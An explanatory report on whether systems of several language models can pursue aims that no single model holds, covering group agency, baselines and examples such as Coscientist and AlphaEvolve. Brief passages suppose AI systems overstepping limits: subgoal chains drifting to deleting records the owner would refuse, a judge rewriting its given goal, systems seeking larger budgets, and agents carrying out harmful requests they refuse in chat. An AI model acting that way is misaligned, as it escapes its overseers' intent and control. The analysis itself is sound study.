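# Whether a system of several AI models can pursue an aim that none of its models pursues alone

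## What the question means

A multi-model AI system is a program that calls language models repeatedly, often several different ones, and feeds the output of one call into the next. One model may draft a plan, another may write the code, and a third may look for mistakes, while ordinary software runs the code and returns the error messages. These systems now work for hours or days on software projects and scientific experiments. The question is whether such a system can behave as one agent with a steady aim when none of its models does so alone, and how anyone could tell.

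Philosophers first debated this question about companies, as Fourie (2026) recounts in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. French held in 1979 that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of its staff into an intention of the company. Velasquez replied that actions originate only in the members, and that a company has intentions in an "as-if" sense at most. List, a later defender of group agency, counts firms, courts and states as real agents because nobody can make sense of their behaviour without treating them as goal-directed. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on large language models.

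### From one call to a system

A language model is a very large file of numbers, its parameters, together with a specification of how to compute with them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model this way. The prompt, or input text, is not part of the model, and neither are the intermediate numbers that the computation produces and discards. In one call, the model turns a prompt into a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Software picks a fragment, appends it and repeats the step until the answer ends. A long answer can contain a good deal of reasoning, but the call doesn't change the parameters, and nothing from it carries over to the next call unless something adds it to the new prompt. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes models as stateless between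 sessions for this reason.

The rest comes from the scaffold, which is the ordinary code, prompts and storage that determine which model to call, with what input, and what happens to its output. Tools let a model's output affect the world, because the code treats certain lines of it as commands and runs a search or a program. Memory is text that the scaffold stores and later puts back into a prompt. In a loop, the result of an action repeatedly becomes input to the next decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes a system without a loop as a prompt or a fixed workflow, not an agent. Usage varies a little, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, counts the tools themselves as scaffolding.

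A system is the models together with the code, memory, tools and message channels that connect them. A component is one model with the prompt and inputs the system gives it. The same parameters can therefore be used for several components, such as a planner with one prompt and a critic with another, so a group of five components may share a single set of parameters.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, treats an agent's behaviour as a joint product of parameters and scaffold. The scaffold's share can be large. Yao and colleagues, cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, used a simple scaffold to raise success at the Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, from about 7% to as much as 74%. On a set of machine-learning competitions, Jiang and colleagues raised the share of solutions by OpenAI's o1-preview that beat the median human score from 13.6%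 to 59.1%. Those models are old now, but the question of what a model does still has no single answer unless we specify its scaffold.

### Steering is less than agency

Behaviour is directed if it tends towards one outcome and adjusts to keep serving that outcome when circumstances change. A thermostat's behaviour is a little like this. When set to 20 degrees, it switches the heater on as the room cools and off as the room warms, in any season and with the window open or shut. A rock that happens to block a pipe shows no directed behaviour, because if the pipe were wider, water would flow past and the rock would do nothing to stop it.

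Now replace the heater with a cooling unit on the same switch. The room falls to 19 degrees, the thermostat switches the unit on, the room falls to 18, and the switch stays on while the room gets colder and colder. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. On their definition, agents are systems that would adapt their policy, the rule that links what they observe to what they do, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The thermostat copes with changes in the weather but not with a change in what its own switch does. (Their definition also yields a formal causal test, which needs its own treatment.)

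Other accounts do not set so sharp a threshold. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room scores low, but above zero. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) also treats agency as a matter of degree, and one of its criteria is how much of the method an operator can leave unspecified. On either view, a system of models can have more agency than its components without crossing any threshold, and it is probably more realistic to look for this difference in degree.

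An agent with one aim must also be self-consistent, meaning that its judgments at any one time do not contradict each other and its aim stays steady across steps, runs and contexts. Even a single model can't be assumed to meet this standard. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young review evidence that changes in wording that don't affect the meaning can greatly change a model's answers, and that larger models and further training have not fixed this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a change of context easily alters the beliefs one would ascribe to a model, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A group of models might therefore be more self-consistent than any model in it, or less so.

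### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system or component can achieve when it is set to try, while a propensity is what it tends to do without being pushed to do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that has the capability to explain how to develop a bioweapon but lacks the propensity, so it refrains.

Groups can differ from their members both in what they can do and in what they are directed towards. Hammond and colleagues use termites to illustrate both differences. A termite colony can build a mound, but a single termite cannot. The goal of building a mound also predicts the colony's behaviour well, while it would be odd to model a single termite as having that goal. Their software examples separate the two differences. A system that combines a program that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one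 that synthesises chemicals may be able to design dangerous compounds that none of the three could design alone, but it could have this capability without tending to use it. Their other example is hypothetical: moderation bots on a social network, each programmed only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted content, together shift users' political views. This could happen without any individual bot becoming more skilled.

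Capability and propensity need different evidence. A few clean successes are enough to show a capability, provided luck and outside help cannot explain them, and the experimenter may encourage the behaviour as much as they like. A test of propensity must measure how often the behaviour appears without that encouragement, across many situations in which the system could readily do something else. Failure is ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that never reaches a goal may have the goal but lack the skill to reach it, and tests for this by rearranging a grid world in ways that leave its difficulty unchanged.

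Abilities and tendencies also differ mathematically. Test theory usually models the probability of success on a task as P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the subject's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how steep the curve is, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this curve is wrong for a tendency, because a subject can have too much or too little of it. The paper instead multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product so that it peaks at 1 midway between l and u. One of its examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best, and a chooser can miss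 it by being too timid or too reckless. In the paper's experiments, tendencies and abilities together predicted performance better than either did alone. Adding a cautious component to a group can therefore improve or worsen the result, depending on how cautious the group already was.

Systems have propensities just as they have capabilities. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation by Yin and colleagues on 750 embodied tasks, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. In other experiments, collected by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat window often carried them out when run as agents. A chat test of each model therefore cannot establish the claim that "no component tends to do this".

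### What "alone" means

A component baseline is a component's performance on its own under stated conditions. The baseline depends heavily on those conditions, and it is useful to distinguish three of them.

- The single call: the model gets the task once and answers.
- The solo loop: the same model runs in a loop of its own, with the same tools as the system.
- The pooled copies: several copies of the model work without seeing each other's output, and a simple rule such as a majority vote combines their results.

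Suppose a system with a planner, a coder and a tester fixes 60 bugs out of 100, while a single call to the same model fixes 20. One copy of the model, allowed to run the tests and try again, also fixes 60. The system's gain over the single call therefore came from seeing the test results, and this comparison shows no added benefit from dividing the work.

Pooling can be just as deceptive. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and the copies err independently, a majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time. No copy has learned anything from another. (Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller.)

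Published comparisons use baselines close to these. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) compared several multi-agent systems with a plain model, a pool of three answers and a single agent that writes code. The choice of baseline can change whether the multi-agent system comes out ahead. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of multi-agent system the same budget of reasoning text on questions that require chaining several facts. The single agent matched or beat the groups unless something degraded its use of the material in its prompt.

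All this applies to aims as well as skill, though people seldom run the comparison for aims. A system for handling refunds might drift over a month towards refusing them. If one model in a solo loop drifts the same way, the group is not needed to explain it. If every copy leans slightly towards refusal, and the pooled copies show the same total effect, the system has only added up a tendency its components already had. Hammond and colleagues do not count such accumulation as emergent behaviour. The interesting case would be a drift that appears in the system but under none of the three baselines.

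### Reading a system as an agent

The usual way to talk about aims without first settling what minds are is the intentional stance, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in 1971 and developed in a 1987 book of that name. *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) sets out three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physical make-up, from knowledge of how its makers designed it to work, or by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. The third is the intentional stance, and it is judged by how well it predicts. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) stresses that the stance is neutral on whether the thing is a "true" agent, so Velasquez and List could both use it. The drawback is that the stance is too easy to apply. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that the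 same system can generally be read as an agent in many different ways, and *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) warns that talk which is harmless shorthand about a watch needs more care with a thing whose output looks so human. A collective agent is a group whose joint behaviour is well predicted by treating it as one agent with one aim. Calling a group a collective agent means little unless that prediction beats a more mundane one, such as "each component does what its prompt tells it to".

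Philosophers also distinguish two senses in which a whole may have a property that its parts lack. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their interactions, but finding it requires running or simulating the whole system, not just examining the parts one at a time. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards while every car in it drives forwards. A strongly emergent property would not follow even from a complete account of the parts and their interactions, and some philosophers have claimed that consciousness is such a property. Only weak emergence is at issue for AI systems. An engineer can record the code, the parameters, and every prompt, output, tool result and random draw. Replaying the system with all of these held fixed gives the same behaviour, so no further law is needed to explain it. A group-level description can still be useful. *Contextual emergence of intentionality*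 (2014) quotes Dennett's thought experiment about Martians who can predict Wall Street molecule by molecule. Dennett argued that if they did not also see the traders as having beliefs and desires, they would miss patterns that are really there. Similarly, someone with a complete log of ten thousand messages could miss a pattern in it. Every proposal to stop early might get dropped somewhere between the planner and the critic, for instance, and no single message would show it.

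### Where the system ends

These comparisons are meaningless until someone specifies what the system includes, and changing what it includes can change the answer. For example, Kenton and colleagues deny that the thermostat is an agent, but they accept that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one, because designers who knew about the cooling unit would have built a different thermostat.

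The answer can depend on whether users, code and files count as part of the system. If a user types "keep going, and remember the deadline" whenever the work wanders, the steadiness comes from the user, and counting the user as part of the system attributes that steadiness to the system. An engineer may write a loop that repeats until a sales figure rises. That system pursues an aim that no model in it pursues, but only because a person wrote the aim into the code, and nobody would call this a discovery. The components may also keep a notes file that records what they are working towards. If the file counts as part of the system, it is the system's memory and its contents are part of the system's aim; otherwise, the components are following instructions from outside the system.

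Sun and colleagues offer a workable definition of a system as one or more models, an interface to the environment, and the configuration that connects them. The user's input comes from outside, so a stored system prompt is part of the system but a typed request is not. It seems reasonable to extend this to files by including those the system keeps for its own later use and excluding those it merely works on. Designers and the training process are also outside the system, since otherwise every product would count as having its maker's aims.

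At least one court has already had to distinguish a system from its underlying model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an application, over its obscene output. The court blamed the developers rather than the model because it found that parts of the system outside the model had elicited that output.

Enactivist philosophers reject the whole procedure. Fourie reports that they hold that a real agent marks itself off from its surroundings, so a system is not an agent if an observer has to draw its boundary. By that standard, no present system of language models is an agent, and there is little left to investigate. The intentional stance sets a weaker standard, but it lets the observer move the boundary until an agent appears, so the observer has to fix the boundary before the test.

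## How goals, planning, memory and action are divided between components

Once an observer has drawn a boundary around a system, the next step is to identify what each part does. An agent needs goals (outcomes it acts to bring about), situational awareness (an understanding of the circumstances that matter for those goals), planning capacity (the ability to choose actions that serve the goals) and implementation capacity (the ability to carry those actions out). Someone who wants to catch the 8.15 to York has a goal, knows the time and the distance to the station, works out that walking would take too long, and has the money for a taxi. These four elements are closely intertwined in a person, but in a system of models separate parts can supply each one, and the scaffold passes information between them.

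People have long split agency this way. A client who sees a career coach has the goal, knows the situation and can act, and gets only the plan from the coach. The coach is a planning adviser and relies on the client's description, as a chatbot does when a user asks it what to do about a difficult boss. A planning oracle also supplies the situational awareness. A doctor, for example, runs tests, diagnoses the problem and prescribes a treatment that the patient carries out at home. The party that acts need not be able to plan. A listed company is a legal entity with the goal of making money for its shareholders, and its directors do the planning.

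The user of an agentic tool supplies little more than the goal, and the tool plans and acts. A voice assistant that books a restaurant is a simple example. In a more complex one, a contractor builds a website to a client's brief and handles whatever problems come up, without necessarily knowing why the client wanted the site. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goal, which now exists only in the will because the person who had it has died.

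The four parts cannot be cleanly separated. Situational awareness depends on both planning and the goal, because deciding to look for information is part of planning, and the goal determines what information is worth finding. Planners also have biases. A friend who would never suggest anything illegal narrows the range of plans, which is fairly harmless, but an adviser with a stake in the outcome may steer the plan towards their own goal. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it, so at least some planning is free of ulterior motives. It is much less clear whether developers can train a strong general planner without giving it motives as a side effect.

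### Three conditions, in grades

The four-part split gives no measure of how much agency the assembled parts have. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, offer a rough one. Their paper, from IBM Research, builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues that excluded the thermostat. A system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions:

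- Action generation: it can produce actions in the direction of some objective, using information from its environment.
- Outcome model: it can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- Adaptation: when that relation changes, it can change its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves its progress towards the objective.

Each condition has three grades. Action generation is reactive if it depends only on the latest reading, stateful if it uses a running summary of the situation, and epistemic if it draws on flexible knowledge and beliefs. The outcome model can cover associations (what tends to go with what), interventions (what happens if the agent takes a given action) or counterfactuals (what would have happened if the agent had acted differently). Adaptation is contextual if behaviour varies with the context, parametric if the underlying rule changes, and reflective if the agent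 can replace one whole strategy with another.

| | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | reactive | none | none |
| Autonomous car | stateful | intervention | contextual |
| Robotic gripper | stateful | intervention | parametric |
| Language model | stateful | association | contextual |
| Human | epistemic | counterfactual | reflective |

The low grade for language models rests largely on studies from 2023, so it is less reliable now. More importantly, none of these five examples is a group of models. Miehling and colleagues argue that a system can reach a higher grade than any of its parts, and propose three ways this could happen. An agent that learns about the same thing through several channels, such as text, images and the results of its own actions, could cross-check them and form more stable concepts, much as infants do by looking, touching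 and moving. An agent that predicts the result of each action and corrects itself when it is wrong could build a causal model from its errors. And agents that report their confidence to each other could learn when they are likely to be wrong.

The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from psychology and neuroscience. The paper reports no experiment in which a system of models scores above its members, and it acknowledges that no known agentic system explicitly uses the brain-like error correction it describes. It also stresses that none of this happens automatically. The general claim is therefore a hypothesis, though a modest version is easy to illustrate.

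### A loop with its aim in a text file

Suppose a shop's nightly sales report takes 42 minutes to run. The owner writes one sentence in a text file, saying that the report must finish in under 10 minutes and its totals must not change. A language model, the proposer, receives this sentence and a log, and proposes one change to the report's code. An ordinary program, the runner, tries the change on a copy and returns the totals and the time each stage took. A second model, the judge, receives the sentence, the proposal and the runner's figures, decides whether to keep the change, and adds an entry to the log. At the start of each call, a model has only its parameters and its prompt.

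In the first cycle, the log contains only the starting run time. The proposer suggests an index, a lookup list that lets the database find rows without reading every one. The runner reports a run time of 18 minutes and unchanged totals. The judge keeps the change and notes in the log that 18 minutes is still too slow, and that most of that time is spent converting foreign payments into pounds.

The proposer receives that entry in its next prompt and suggests splitting the conversions between four processes that run at once. The report now takes 7 minutes, but the total is £208 lower than before. The judge rejects the change and the runner restores the earlier copy. The new log entry records that the report got faster but payments went missing, probably because the processes overwrote each other's results.

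In the third cycle, the proposer drops parallel processes. The code had been looking up an exchange rate for every payment, so the proposer suggests looking up each day's rate once and reusing it. With this change, the report takes 8 minutes and the totals match. The judge records that both conditions hold, and the scaffold stops the loop.

This small system meets all three conditions for functional agency. It produces actions towards an objective, its log links those actions to measured results, and it changes what it does when a result is bad. If the index had slowed the report down, the log would have shown it, and the next proposal would probably have been different. The thermostat can't adjust like this if its switch starts to have the opposite effect. The runner meets none of the conditions by itself, and a single call to the proposer can suggest a change but ends before anyone knows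 what the change did. A log and a few lines of code were enough to move the loop from association to intervention, in the table's terms. Adaptation is still only contextual, because no parameters change.

The aim is mostly in the file. If the owner replaces the sentence there with one about memory use, the same models start working towards that instead. But the judge also affects what the system aims at, because its verdicts determine which changes are kept. If the scaffold had sent the judge only the running time, the parallel version would have passed, and the system would have produced a fast report with wrong totals, whatever the file contained.

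Removing the parts one at a time shows what each contributes:

- Without the goal file, the proposer has nothing to aim at and can only offer general tidying. If the file disappears after the first cycle, however, half of the aim survives, because a model can infer from the log that the report should be faster. Nothing in the log yet mentions the totals.
- Without the log, successes persist but failures don't. The index is still there for the next call to find, while the rejected change has left no trace, so the proposer may suggest the same four processes again and again.
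- Without the runner, the system only produces advice, and the judge has to go by how plausible each proposal looks.
- Without the judge, a line of code could compare the times and totals, so this particular goal would survive. A goal such as "make the report easier to read" would not, because something has to read the report.

One model running in a loop with the same file and log would probably do as well as two. The example shows how an aim can be stored outside every model's parameters, but it gives no reason to think that a group can have an aim that a single looped model would lack.

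Commercial systems and laboratory systems that run experiments divide labour in much the same way. Anthropic has described a system for building applications with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, which uses written artefacts to carry context between sessions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that separates the log of events from the loop that calls the company's model, Claude, and from the environment where code runs. If the loop crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

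The best division of labour can also change with the model. One version of Claude tended to stop working too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process at once, so Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold delete that text and start afresh. A later version didn't do this, which made the resets unnecessary.

### Whose aim it is

One objection is that the aim belongs to the shop owner, who wrote the sentence, and that writing down a wish doesn't make the paper an agent. People usually reply by distinguishing autonomy in means, which is the freedom to choose how to reach a given end, from autonomy in ends, which is the freedom to choose the end itself. Miehling and colleagues require only autonomy in means for functional agency. Chai and Railton see it as much of the practical value of AI agents, since driverless taxis would be useless if passengers had to specify every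 action needed to reach their destination. The shop owner likewise didn't choose the index or the reuse of exchange rates, and may not know what either is.

The point about ends has to be conceded. The reply is only that the system selects and revises its own means, and that several of its parts share this work.

Miehling and colleagues argue that when one agent splits up a task and assigns a subgoal to another, the pair has some autonomy in ends that neither has alone. This depends partly on what is called an end, because the second agent's end is one of the first agent's means, and the pair still serves the original task. They argue more convincingly that as a chain of subgoals grows, the original instruction constrains each new subgoal less. For example, "make the report faster" can become "reduce the load on the database", and then "delete the old records". Each subgoal is a plausible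 means to the one before, but the owner would have refused the last.

Instructions also leave gaps. Economists have long argued that no contract can cover every contingency, so it matters who has the right to decide what it leaves open. The owner's sentence doesn't cover the electricity bill or the other programs on the same server, and a proposer that trades these off against speed is deciding part of what the owner wants. The goal file could also include rules for changing it. If the judge were allowed to rewrite the owner's sentence, the system might eventually pursue an aim that no person wrote down, and it would be much harder to argue that the aim was simply the owner's.

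### Unsteady parts

A different objection is that language models are too unstable to build an agent from. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, hold that for something to have an agent's identity, an observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it through a session, recognise it in a later one, and describe it without contradiction. They argue that four features of language models undermine all of these conditions. Models are stateless and sensitive to wording. They also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Finally, they receive information about the world as text or other encoded data, so ambiguous or hostile phrasing can distort how they represent it.

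Perrier and Bennett think a log does not remove this instability. The model's parameters never change, so memory is "just another form of context", and the next output may contradict whatever the log contains. Memory can also make an agent's identity less clear, because two agents may share a model and read overlapping memory stores, or one agent may switch stores mid-task. Tools leave a more orderly record, but a model still writes the commands. Perrier and Bennett suspect that any scaffold rigid enough to remove the instability would unavoidably remove much of the versatility that makes the models useful.

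Statelessness seems the easier part to answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* describes how Anthropic's engineers had one agent set up the environment and another make gradual progress, leaving artefacts for the next session. Anthropic's *Memory tool* also lets Claude create, update and delete files that persist between sessions. A computer's processor keeps nothing when the power goes off, but the computer can resume its work from the disk. Perrier and Bennett accept that a company, which has no body, gets its identity from stable institutional practices such as the law. A scaffold that always fetches the same goal and log looks like a modest version of such a practice.

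Randomness and sensitivity to wording are harder to deal with, because a model can still misinterpret the log. Suppose a model interprets it correctly in 99% of cycles, errors are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. The chance of getting through 100 cycles is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a judge catches nine errors out of ten and has the work redone, the error rate falls to about 0.1% per cycle and the chance of success rises to about 90%. A system can therefore be steadier than the models in it, but only if the judge tends not to make the same mistakes as the proposer, which is doubtful when both use the same parameters.

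Perrier and Bennett grant that identity may not matter for low-risk uses as long as the system works, but they think it does for complex planning with high stakes. It also matters for the question in this report, because a steady aim requires something that lasts long enough to have it. In *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), they propose measuring how well a system keeps its identity over time, including how it recovers after its state is disturbed. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) reports tests of this kind, in which agents running on several models selectively left out parts of the identity that the experimenters had installed.

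### Competence without a single agent

Even a stable and competent system may not be one agent. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues against the common assumption that any system made of rational agents must itself act as a single rational agent. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services. Each performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, and some develop new services.

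The argument begins with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An agent that never acts meets these consistency conditions, and so does one that acts only once, because neither has an opportunity to contradict itself. A highly capable translation service can therefore be fully rational in this sense without having any aim beyond the text it is translating.

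A system made of rational parts is not necessarily rational as a whole. Drexler points out that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and that rational players can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. Some services have opposed tasks, such as proposing plans and criticising them. An outsider can also consult one service without the other, which would make no sense if the two were a single agent.

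All this shows that a system of services need not be one agent, but it still could be. The shop's loop also has opposed roles, and that opposition kept it working towards its goal when the judge rejected a fast report with wrong totals. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a full agent, and that harmful agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it.

Later essays apply the idea to language models. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes that people supply goals as prompts, several models generate plans, others help to evaluate them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan step by step within a budget. One very capable model could fill all of these roles. *Role Architectures*, a companion essay, reserves the choice of plan for people. It also recommends running each task as a separate episode where possible and keeping any lasting memory in a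 form that people can inspect. Even writing a long-term plan can be a short, separate task. The shop's loop differs from this design mainly because a model chooses the plan. It would fit fairly well if the owner took over the judge's role and cleared the log after each job.

*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, explains that Drexler is mapping what people could build, not predicting what they will. Critics doubt that such designs would stay under control. One reader of *The Open Agency Model* objected that even if every component is mostly well behaved, the system as a whole is under strong pressure to, for example, obtain a larger budget. Companies and ant colonies have many parts, yet it can be very hard to change what they pursue. Dividing roles doesn't by itself make a goal easy to change, since that depends on who can edit the goal and whether the other parts respond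 to the edit.

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* challenges the idea of a planner without motives. In the discussion of the post, someone objects that a person can devise a plan for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply is that this shows only that a person can plan for an outcome without wanting that outcome, when the question was whether a person can plan without wanting anything at all. The earlier burglar example has the same weakness, because the householder who imagines the break-in wants to keep burglars out.

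*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's recent synthesis, takes the opposite view, that models can apply goal-directed behaviour to a task without being organised around it. The two sides still agree on some points. The post on wanting accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that are coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffold is meant to produce them. A note to *Role Architectures* warns that training on human feedback could give models strong preferences of their own. A proposer trained that way might still have an aim after the owner had deleted the file.

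## Systems that design, run and revise experiments

In April 2023, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) of Carnegie Mellon University described a system of language models that could plan a chemical reaction, write code for a laboratory robot and fix that code when it failed. They called these abilities "emergent" in the title of their preprint, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*. That December, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) named the system Coscientist and reported more tests in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. If its abilities came from combining its parts, Coscientist would be an early example of a system that can do what its parts can't.

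One instance of GPT-4, the Planner, is at the centre of the system. A user types a request for a reaction, and the Planner replies with one of four commands:

- GOOGLE sends a question to the Web searcher, a second language model that searches the internet, reads pages and writes back an answer.
- DOCUMENTATION retrieves the parts of an equipment manual that best match a question. For some equipment, a separate call to GPT-4 condenses them.
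- PYTHON runs code in an isolated container, without a language model.
- EXPERIMENT sends a protocol to the equipment, or prints it for a person to follow.

Whatever comes back, whether an answer, a number or an error message, enters the Planner's conversation as if the user had typed it.

The main demonstration was a pair of cross-coupling reactions, which use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon-based fragments. Boiko and colleagues gave Coscientist a plate of reagents, an empty plate, and a heater–shaker released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose suitable reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote a protocol, but used the wrong name for one of the heater–shaker's functions. It corrected the name after checking the manual, and the new protocol ran. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand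 but made none of the decisions.

The preprint describes another correction, in which the Planner rewrote a calculation because its code used a software library that the container didn't have. The new version ran but displayed nothing, so the Planner added the missing print command. In both cases the clue came from ordinary software or a manual, and no second model had to find the mistake. But when Coscientist had to identify coloured liquids from their light absorption, it needed a hint to think about how different colours absorb light.

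### What Coscientist's comparisons isolate

Boiko and colleagues tested the Web searcher most directly. They asked it and several models without web access how to make seven compounds, and graded the answers from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct and very detailed), with 3 as the pass mark. The GPT-4 version of the searcher scored 5 in every trial for four compounds, including aspirin, and was the only one to pass on ibuprofen. Some of the other models beat it on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, which are both very common. The searcher was one model with a search tool, so the test shows how much web access helped in 2023, but not whether a Planner and a searcher together do better than one GPT-4 that searches for itself.

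The other comparison was a game in which the player chose reaction conditions, saw the yield and chose again, up to 20 times. The yields came from two published datasets that covered every combination the player could choose. Boiko and colleagues scored each choice by its normalised advantage, (y − m)/(b − m), where y is its yield, m is the average yield and b is the best possible yield. Random choices score 0 on average. If the average yield is 40% and the best is 90%, a choice that yields 65% scores 0.5.

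GPT-4's scores rose over the rounds, while those of Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next trial, stayed near zero. Including ten random yields in the opening prompt improved GPT-4's first guess but not the best yield it eventually found. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to write its choices in the required format. GPT-4 may have seen the datasets in training, though its first guesses would then probably have been better. These comparisons vary the model and the starting data but not the modules. The game requires only one model and a table of results, so the best evidence that Coscientist learns from experiments is about a single model choosing trials in a loop.

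### What an experiment adds

Suppose a chemist wants to know which of 16 catalysts works best, and nothing in the literature or in any model's training favours one over another. The uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. It will still be 4 bits after one model writes ten thousand words about the catalysts and three others criticise what it wrote.

The general rule is the data processing inequality. Let X be the unknown fact, M everything the models start with (parameters and prompts), and T any text they then produce. T depends on X only through M, so it can't carry more information about X than M does. In symbols, I(X; T) ≤ I(X; M), where I is the number of bits that one thing carries about another. An experiment with result E can add I(X; E | M), the information about X in the result that the models did not already have. A test that shows which half of the 16 catalysts contains the best one supplies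 1 bit, or about 0.53 bits if the test is wrong 10% of the time.

More text still helps when the models already have enough information to work out an answer but haven't done so. This is the case in mathematics, where the score of a candidate solution follows from its definition. A program that computes the score adds no information about the outside world, but a model often can't calculate it reliably on its own, so the computed score is as useful to it as a measurement.

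Any loop that includes an experiment has this benefit, whatever generates the proposals. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a robot that long predates today's language models and worked from a computer model of yeast metabolism. Adam formed hypotheses, ran experiments, interpreted the results and repeated the cycle. It identified twelve genes responsible for particular chemical reactions in yeast.

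*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, also called Robin, that puts language models into a similar loop. Two agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data. As input, the team gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed helping certain cells in the retina to engulf more debris. It then drew on about 400 papers to suggest 30 existing drugs, which a language model ranked in a tournament.

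People tested the top five, and a compound called Y-27632 increased the cells' uptake. Robin then recommended measuring which genes the compound affected, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. Robin also proposed a second batch of drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug from the same family as Y-27632. A single paper in the literature search had pointed to Y-27632, but the team needed laboratory experiments to find out which of the proposed drugs worked best in this test.

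Finch found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which cells to count, and Finch's own results can vary between runs. People did all the laboratory work, and they replaced the material that Robin had proposed for the cells to engulf with beads that were easier to get. Robin's loop found a promising drug, but the main results include no run with an agent removed, so it may not have needed three agents.

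### Removing parts from a search loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a better test of what the parts contribute, because its developers removed some of them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a function that scores any version of it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the evaluator to fitness in natural selection. In each cycle, the scaffold prompts a Gemini model with some earlier programs from a database to get an edit, then scores the edited program and stores it. A fast model supplies many edits, and a slower, stronger one supplies occasional better ones.

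AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best general method had needed 49 for 56 years. One of its evolved programs for problems of this kind was the product of 15 successive edits, so no single call wrote it. On matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues compared the full system with five reduced versions:

- No evolution: every prompt contains the original program, so improvements can't accumulate.
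- No context: the prompt leaves out background on the problem.
- No meta-prompts: the models can't write instructions for later prompts.
- Limited editing: the models can change only one function, not the whole file.
- Small model only: the system loses its stronger model.

Novikov and colleagues also tested the first two versions on a second problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. They report the results as curves averaged over three runs, without a table of numbers, and conclude that every part made a significant difference.

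The version without evolution is a form of pooled copies, since it makes many independent attempts and the evaluator picks the best. AlphaEvolve's gain over this version is evidence that building on earlier attempts helps. The test with the small model is less informative because it shows only that a stronger model helps, not that two models together beat the stronger one alone.

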